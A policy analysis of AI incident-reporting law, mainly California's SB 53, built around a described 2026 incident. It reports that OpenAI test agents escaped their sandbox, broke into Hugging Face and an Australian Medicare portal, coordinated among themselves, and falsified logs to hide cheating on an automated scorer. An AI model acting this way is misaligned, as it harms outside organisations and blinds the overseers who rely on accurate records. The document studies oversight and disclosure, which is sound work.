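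Doeleman and colleagues' argument about profit shifting applies beyond tax. If a rule pushes a company to reduce a total but does not show where the total comes from, the company will cut back where it loses the least profit. A company that reports only a worldwide accident count, for example, could make its least profitable operations safer and leave the dangerous, lucrative ones unchanged. Separate figures for each country or product would expose this.

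Rauter cites some more direct evidence from companies that had to include their mine-safety records in their financial reports, and from Chinese companies that had to report on their social responsibility. Their conduct improved, but their productivity and profits fell. These findings suggest that disclosure can improve safety at some cost to the companies that report, and that cost would give an advantage to rivals the rules don't cover.

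## California's AI incident law and the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

Like the payment rules for oil companies, California's law on frontier AI applies to the company rather than the site, so a developer can't escape it just by moving a data centre. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. OpenAI did not have to relocate to get that result, because the law defines a reportable incident so narrowly.

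### What developers must disclose

SB 53 is a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI companies, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its replacement, SB 53, as "very light-touch".

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither definition depends on where the training takes place.

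| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review, with major changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | State officials |
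| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | State officials |

In its framework, a company describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A company must follow the framework it has published, although California sets no minimum safety standard. SB 53 is therefore not quite a pure disclosure requirement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its framework when it released a coding model with a high cybersecurity risk rating (Fortune, 2026).

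Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't set out what an adequate assessment involves. Arnold and Llerena warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that this kind of duty can reward a company for assessing its risks less thoroughly, or not at all.

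An incident report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

The public cannot obtain incident reports or internal risk summaries under California's public records law. State officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

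Only the state's attorney general can sue for fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company the law counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer has to report only four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and someone is killed or suffers "bodily injury" as a result.
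2. Harm occurs through the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques" against the company that developed it, in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" that the company has in place. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". It must also happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

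A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

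These thresholds produce odd results. A developer must report losing control of a model if one person breaks a wrist as a result. If the model instead does $900 million of damage to computer systems and nobody is hurt, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

The same law's whistleblower section defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, so the theft of a model's weights counts if it causes property damage, even without an injury. But that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, and does not widen the company's duty to report.

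### The breach and the hearing

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It had turned off safeguards that normally stop them from attempting cyberattacks, and it meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. The models, working as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, also took part.

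The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
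| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 10 August | Two committees of the California State Assembly hold a hearing |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers publish detailed reports |

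If the breach had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, six days before the hearing.

Legislators did not call the hearing in response to the breach. Its chair, Jacqui Irwin, said they had already scheduled it, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The agenda, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists Anthropic and OpenAI on one panel and the Office of Emergency Services on another. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

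### Applying the definition

Snow was clearly right about the first three categories. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the breach, which rules out the first and third. The financial harm was limited and far below the $1 billion that the second requires. Apart from its scale, the breach closely matched the law's description of a catastrophe, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

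The fourth category is harder, because it does not require any harm. It does require several things to be true at once.

**Deception.** When Arnold and Llerena analysed the breach in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that agents had put considerable effort into falsifying the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers examined contained some falsification. The examples they found were all small tests, but they could have missed subtler ones.

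**Subverting the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to check for cheating. OpenAI could argue that they were aiming for a passing grade, not trying to escape its supervision. Breaking through a barrier is also not obviously the same as deceiving the person who built it. But a developer needs accurate records to monitor its models, so falsifying them can undermine monitoring whatever the motive.

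OpenAI had systems that monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. The less a developer monitors its models, the weaker the case for a report under the law, because there is less monitoring for the models to subvert.

**The exception for evaluations.** California's law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is sensible because researchers often test whether a model will deceive them, and the state has little use for an emergency report each time one does. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply.

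**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the damage it could do, and a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Both readings are reasonable because the law provides no baseline for judging whether a risk has increased.

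The breach was reportable only if it met every condition, so the overall chance can be low even when only one condition is more likely to fail than to hold. Suppose, using hypothetical odds, that a lawyer puts the chance of proving deception at 90 percent, of proving subversion of controls or monitoring at 50 percent, of the exception not applying at 80 percent, and of increased risk at 40 percent. If the conditions are independent, the chance that the breach was reportable is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 14 percent, and the lawyer could comfortably advise the company not to file.

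Snow's answer was therefore defensible but open to dispute. It came 16 days before the findings about falsified records, which are the best evidence against it.

### The state's defence and its critics

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. This is fair, since the state would learn nothing about frontier models from an SB 53 report on, for example, a criminal stealing an AI company's payroll data. But the intruder in this breach was the AI, so it was not an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

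The legislature's findings at the start of the law support both sides. One describes incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, which fits the state's narrow reading. Another describes it as a way to help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, which fits the July breach fairly well. Developers must also state in each report whether the incident involved internal use, so legislators evidently expected some reports about models not yet available to the public.

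Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, gave a different defence, saying SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does include a yearly review, starting by January 2027, but it covers only the definitions of which models and developers count as frontier and which developers count as large. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to rewrite that definition. The legislature would have to amend the law, as OpenAI has since urged, according to Constantin in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

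Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and stronger precautions against losing control of models. Nobody can test these claims now, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made his claim. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

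Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53's definition makes deception and danger conditions for officials to receive the details of an incident. Officials often need those details to tell whether a model was deceptive or whether an event points to a larger danger. The July breach supports their objection, because the evidence of deception emerged only after researchers had spent days going through records that OpenAI did not have to show anyone.

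The objection is more serious because SB 53 exists mainly to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, and concludes that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### How the facts came out

The public first learned of the breach from Hugging Face. The company detected and stopped the intruder, told law enforcement and announced the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the source until four days later.

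OpenAI (2026) then published an account it labelled preliminary, which later reports changed in two important ways. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and another OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May. OpenAI also wrote that the models were so focused on the test that they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could disguise their cheating. About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

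In late July, executives at other AI companies demanded more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, Fortune reported. OpenAI published the 37-page report on 26 August. Forlini noted that it left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents and was less technical than the report Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier.

The outside inquiry appeared the same day. Its three researchers came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. At OpenAI's invitation, they worked at its offices for six days over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, though it supplied about $400,000 of free computing credits.

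But OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. The researchers could look only at 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. They agreed to seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement ruled out questions about:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
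- how far the security breach had extended;
- how well OpenAI had investigated it;
- whether the planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The researchers reported that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. They took this into account in drafting and editing, but stood by their conclusions.

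The inquiry therefore explained the agents' behaviour much better than the company's. Calvin told Mission Local that what OpenAI had known, and when, remained an open question. Members of Congress demanded key records from the company, with little success. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. It may get further because he can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements covers voluntary announcements as well as required reports, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

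An SB 53 report would not have settled these questions either. OpenAI could have complied by filing a confidential report with a date, a few sentences and a note that the incident involved internal use. Its voluntary blog post of 21 July contained far more. With a legal duty, however, the state would have heard about the breach even if Hugging Face had never noticed it and OpenAI had wanted to stay silent.

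### What California may be missing

Several other incidents suggest that this advantage could be substantial. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs. Its representative told the August hearing that the company had found three cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems because a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had apparently missed these cases until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Meta later disclosed unauthorised access by its models too.

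More of OpenAI's own incidents came to light. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes one in May involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the German case or those at Anthropic and Meta.

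California missed these events even though OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco and kept testing its models there. This happened because SB 53 requires developers to report most kinds of incidents only if they cause injury or enormous damage. California's old robotaxi rules had a similar gap, since they left out cars that blocked traffic without crashing. Under SB 53, a developer can usually keep a near miss private, even though it can reveal as much about a model as a disaster does.

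The law's other duties fill only part of this gap. Developers have to publish a report on a model when they release it, so the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would never need one. OpenAI might have to mention the breach in a confidential quarterly summary of internal risks to officials, but only if it had assessed the incident as a catastrophic risk from internal use.

No incident report under SB 53 appears to be publicly known. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lets developers and members of the public submit reports but does not list any. There may have been no qualifying incidents, developers may have failed to report them, or the state may be keeping reports confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone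 is actually complying with SB 53". The first yearly summary could show whether the state has reviewed any reports, but the law covers so few developers that officials may have to keep the summary vague to avoid identifying them.

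## Whether AI companies have moved or withheld products to avoid reporting

No frontier AI developer appears to have moved its headquarters, training or testing because of a duty to report incidents or evaluations. Companies have held AI products back from the European Union, but they mainly blamed privacy and competition law. Moving would rarely help a developer avoid reporting, because the newest laws cover models offered in a market, wherever the developer's staff and servers are. Keeping a model in-house is more likely to work.

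### What a developer would have to move

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Under European Commission (2025) guidelines, they apply to anyone who develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Selling access over the internet or offering the model for download counts as placing it on the market. An American company that still does either in the EU therefore can't avoid these duties by closing its European offices or moving its servers.

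The EU AI Act's strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

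New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file an ownership statement and pay a fee before working on or offering a frontier model in New York.

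Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's law as the first in any state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Another law firm, Clark Hill, says the law may cover developers based outside the state if they develop, deploy or operate frontier models in Illinois.

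| Law | Would moving staff, servers and testing end the duty? | Would leaving the market end it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, if the model is still on offer in the EU | Usually, if the developer clearly rules out use there |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, if the model is still on offer in New York | Only if the developer also does no work on the model there |
| Illinois's 2026 law | Probably the same as New York | Probably the same as New York |

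These answers change if the developer never releases the model, because New York's RAISE Act then depends on where the activity happens. If a company trains, tests and uses a research model partly in New York, then moves all of that work to Oregon, the Act no longer covers the model.

California's law has no such territorial limit, although Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that its laws don't apply outside the state. New York's narrower wording makes its law easier to avoid, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the wording could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits states' power to interfere with business elsewhere.

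### Warnings that companies would leave

In August 2024 OpenAI warned state senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody could test the prediction. SB 53 provides only a partial test, because SB 1047 demanded much more than reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the earlier bill would have required a way to shut models down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. An engineer could have found those provisions intolerable without objecting to SB 53.

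OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar threat in May 2023, saying that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said that it had no plans to leave. Three years later, OpenAI was still operating in the EU and was answering questions from the European Commission.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since SB 53 took effect. The closest case to a departure is Elon Musk's July 2024 announcement that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas. SpaceX has since absorbed his AI company, xAI. But Musk attributed the move to a California law governing what schools tell parents about pupils' gender identity. He announced it more than a year before SB 53 passed, and in August 2024 he publicly backed SB 1047.

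xAI did object strongly to a different disclosure duty. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that this would give away trade secrets. That law covers models offered to Californians, so xAI could not have avoided it by moving and had more to gain from a lawsuit.

AI companies have also built very large data centres in Texas and Tennessee. These are poor evidence that companies are trying to avoid SB 53, because a developer must file the same reports wherever it trains its models. Land and electricity are a much better explanation for the choice of location.

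One reason nobody left may be that SB 53 places little burden on large developers. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while more demanding bills failed. Anthropic had published its own proposal for a transparency law. The record is still short, though, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and New York's and Illinois's duties have not started. A company that gradually hired more of its staff elsewhere might also never say why.

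### Products that reached Europe late

Withholding is much easier to document than relocation, because companies usually announce it. Meta and Apple have provided the best-known examples.

| Product | Held back from | Rule the company blamed | Later availability in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI assistant | June 2024 | Privacy | Arrived in March 2025 with fewer features |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | July 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, with privacy the main dispute | Meta's licence still excluded EU developers in April 2025 |
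| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | June 2024 | Competition | Arrived in spring 2025 |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | Competition | Arrived in December 2025 |

In Meta's privacy dispute, Ireland's data protection regulator had asked the company to delay training models on Europeans' public posts. Apple objected to the Digital Markets Act, which can require it to make new features work with rivals' devices. Google also delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard from June to July 2023 after the Irish regulator asked for more information about privacy.

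No company in these cases named incident or evaluation reporting as its reason. The dates also make it unlikely that reporting was a hidden reason. All but one of the delays began at least a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and in the remaining case Apple complained specifically about competition law. Companies' explanations deserve some scepticism because they have an interest in blaming rules that they want governments to weaken, but a company trying to discredit the AI Act would have had good reason to blame it.

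Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, PPC Land reported. This was the company's clearest protest against the AI Act, and it did not involve withdrawing anything. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

A product can also be unavailable in Europe for reasons unrelated to European rules. According to CSIS, on 12 June 2026 the US government barred people who were not American citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Including these models in a count of products unavailable in Europe that month would overstate the effect of European rules.

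### Models that never reach the market

A developer can keep selling in Europe and still avoid some reporting by using its most capable models only internally. The AI Act does not explicitly say whether it covers internal use. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo from the AI safety group Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question and sets out the arguments.

The argument that the Act covers internal use combines two of its provisions. The Act applies to AI systems that a developer puts into service for its own use in the EU, and it treats a general-purpose model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. A model that works as an agent inside its developer's European offices would therefore count. The Commission's guidelines are narrower and count internal use if it is essential to a product or service for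 others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

Under the first argument, a developer might avoid the Act by letting only its American staff use the model, as long as no one in the EU used its output. This would be relocation on a very small scale, since the company would only need to change who had access.

The Act also exempts models and systems built and used only for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market. Pistillo reads the first exemption narrowly, because a general-purpose model rarely has only one purpose and the Act treats research aimed at products separately.

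Pistillo compares the Act with the EU's chemicals law, which also separates scientific research from product development. It defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions using less than a tonne of a substance a year. If courts applied a similar definition to AI, a developer whose agents had broken out of a test would struggle to argue that the conditions were controlled. But the one-tonne limit has no obvious equivalent for AI, and courts don't have to follow the comparison.

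In August, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations that summer. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The office's questions covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

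Lawyers doubted that the Act covered the breaches, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the inquiry countered that the breaches could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

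The Commission's guidelines say that a model's life begins with its main training run, and that the developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life. This probably gives the Commission a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, than over the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face. Pistillo notes that a company's internal models are often its most capable, so a broad research exemption would hide the models that regulators most need to know about. A developer could use the exemption simply by reclassifying its work as research.

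### Developers in places with weaker duties

The AI Act covers developers that offer models in the EU, even if they are based in a country that requires less disclosure. A Chinese company that offers its model for download in the EU, for example, has placed it on the European market. Releasing a model as open source removes some paperwork duties, but not for models with systemic risk. Enforcement is a bigger obstacle, because the Commission may find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe.

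A developer that wants to avoid European duties can also forbid use of its model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the guidelines make that company responsible for the model. That company did not train the model and may know little about how it behaved in testing, so its reports would probably be worse than the developer's, even if it filed every one.

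The American laws leave a gap for smaller models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the threshold in California and New York. New York's original act also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Legislators dropped that provision, so a distilled model is now covered only if it passes the computing threshold itself, even if it has inherited many of the larger model's abilities.

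### How Washington could remove the duties

Congress could end the state reporting duties without any company moving, because federal law can preempt, or override, state law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order calling on the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). In the order, he also threatened to restrict federal funding to states with burdensome AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt such laws.

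An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Cooley advised companies in March to keep complying with both California's and New York's laws until Congress or the courts acted. Federal preemption would free developers from more reporting duties than any relocation could, because a federal law could remove every state's requirement at once, while a developer that leaves New York still has to report to California.

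How much information regulators received would depend on what replaced the state laws. California and New York both let developers meet their incident reporting duties by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, if the state has approved it. A national law with reporting rules at least that strict would lose little information and would cover developers in all fifty states. A law that preempted the state laws without replacing them would leave the federal government relying on voluntary arrangements, such as its existing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Those tests can show what a model is able to do, but a company could still choose not to report a later incident.

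American preemption would not affect the EU's rules. A developer selling in Europe would still have to send reports to the AI Office, but American officials and the public would have no right to see them.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An AI incident can harm a country the developer has never operated from. In June 2026, someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a portal of statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents the Australian government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

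| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency uses for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal was vulnerable |
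| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had reached no personal information, and officials closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. Australian security agencies had not noticed the breach, so for nearly three months nobody in Australia could fix the weakness or check what the agent had done.

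OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for much of that time, and no law can make a company report a breach it hasn't found. But it sent the email 29 days after recording the breach. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August.

That rule probably would not have covered it, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if a breach had been reportable, news of it might not have reached Canberra, because California's law does not list foreign governments among those with whom officials may share reports. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is more flexible. It lets officials share reports with "other governmental entities" but does not require them to warn anyone.

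Relocation did not cause this failure, since OpenAI had not moved to avoid an Australian reporting duty. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, but the government now plans to introduce one in 2027. If that law applies only to models developed or sold in Australia, it could still fail to cover an unreleased agent running on American servers. To cover such an agent, Australia would need a duty that applies when an AI system causes harm there, and a way to enforce it against a foreign company.

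### Whether developers will follow the strictest rule everywhere

Large developers may find it easiest to follow one demanding standard in every market, as carmakers did with California's emission rules. The three American states' laws are so alike that a developer can write one safety framework and publish one report for each new model. Danny Tobey, a lawyer quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, thinks the California and New York laws could become "a de facto federal standard". A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would go further by letting a developer agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements instead of meeting one of the bill's own.

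This argument works well for documents that developers publish. For example, Illinois will require large developers to post a summary of each audit on their websites, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Californians and Australians will be able to read these summaries too.

Incident reports made in the EU may not reach American officials, because a developer can file one in confidence with the AI Office and send nothing to California. The EU also counts a wider range of harms than the American states, including disruption to infrastructure and violations of people's rights, so many incidents could be reported only to European officials.

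A common standard can also spread a weakness from one state to another. New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so it is just as doubtful there whether an event like the Hugging Face breach would count. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline does not help if the developer decides it has nothing to report.

New York reached this standard by loosening its original act, which required yearly independent audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended version dropped the audits and the ban, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Most of the changes brought the act closer to California's law. CSIS reports that the audit requirement had met fierce opposition, although Illinois adopted one a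 few months later.

New York weakened its law before it took effect, although no developer had left the state. Warnings that companies will leave may influence legislators even when the companies don't intend to go, but the public record doesn't show how much these warnings mattered here compared with ordinary lobbying or the wish to match California.

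## How AI incident and evaluation reporting could be designed

New York loosened its AI law before it took effect, but California may soon tighten its existing law, SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This could mean more reporting, stricter safety requirements or both.

Governor Newsom was more specific, asking state agencies on 18 September how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as agents hacking their way out of tests (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The agencies replied with recommendations on 18 November (summarised in Governor of California (2026), *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly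 on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so one passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to speed it up (Moses (2026), *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Proposals have also come from outside the state government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations. In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

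| Proposal or law | What companies would have to report |
|---|---|
| Newsom's September order | Nothing yet, since it only asked agencies for advice |
| California's November recommendations | More kinds of safety incident, and information about AI systems that do AI research |
| SB 813, on independent verification | Nothing, because audits are voluntary |
| AB 1405, on AI auditors | Nothing from developers, but auditors must join a state registry |
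| Federal guidance of October | Incidents in which an agent defeats its operator's controls, and near misses, all voluntarily |
| GovAI's brief | Incidents and near misses, including in training, testing and internal use, and plans to fix the failures |
| Amodei's proposals | Risk assessments, alongside outside testing and evaluators inside the company |

Amodei's five principles do not include incident reporting. Two of them are speed limits on self-improving AI and slower development at the frontier.

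### Place, market or company

A company can easily escape a rule that covers only testing within a state by testing elsewhere, as Uber did. The oil payment rules applied to companies' operations abroad, but those companies lost business to rivals that the rules didn't cover. An AI law could largely avoid both problems by requiring every developer that sells in its market to report incidents wherever they happen. Moving a test elsewhere would not remove that duty, and developers competing for the same customers would all have it.

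The November recommendations call for baseline standards for all AI companies, whereas SB 53 covers only those that train the largest models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue persuasively in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a size threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. The developer of such a model can't see what happens on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to the companies that deploy it.

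A reporting law could also apply wherever an AI system causes harm. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Such a duty would have been useful to Australia after the Medicare breach.

A broad law is easier to challenge in court. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws, and a judge may object to California regulating a test in Texas. The state would have a stronger case if it demanded information only about models that Californians use, but developers could then withhold information about unreleased models.

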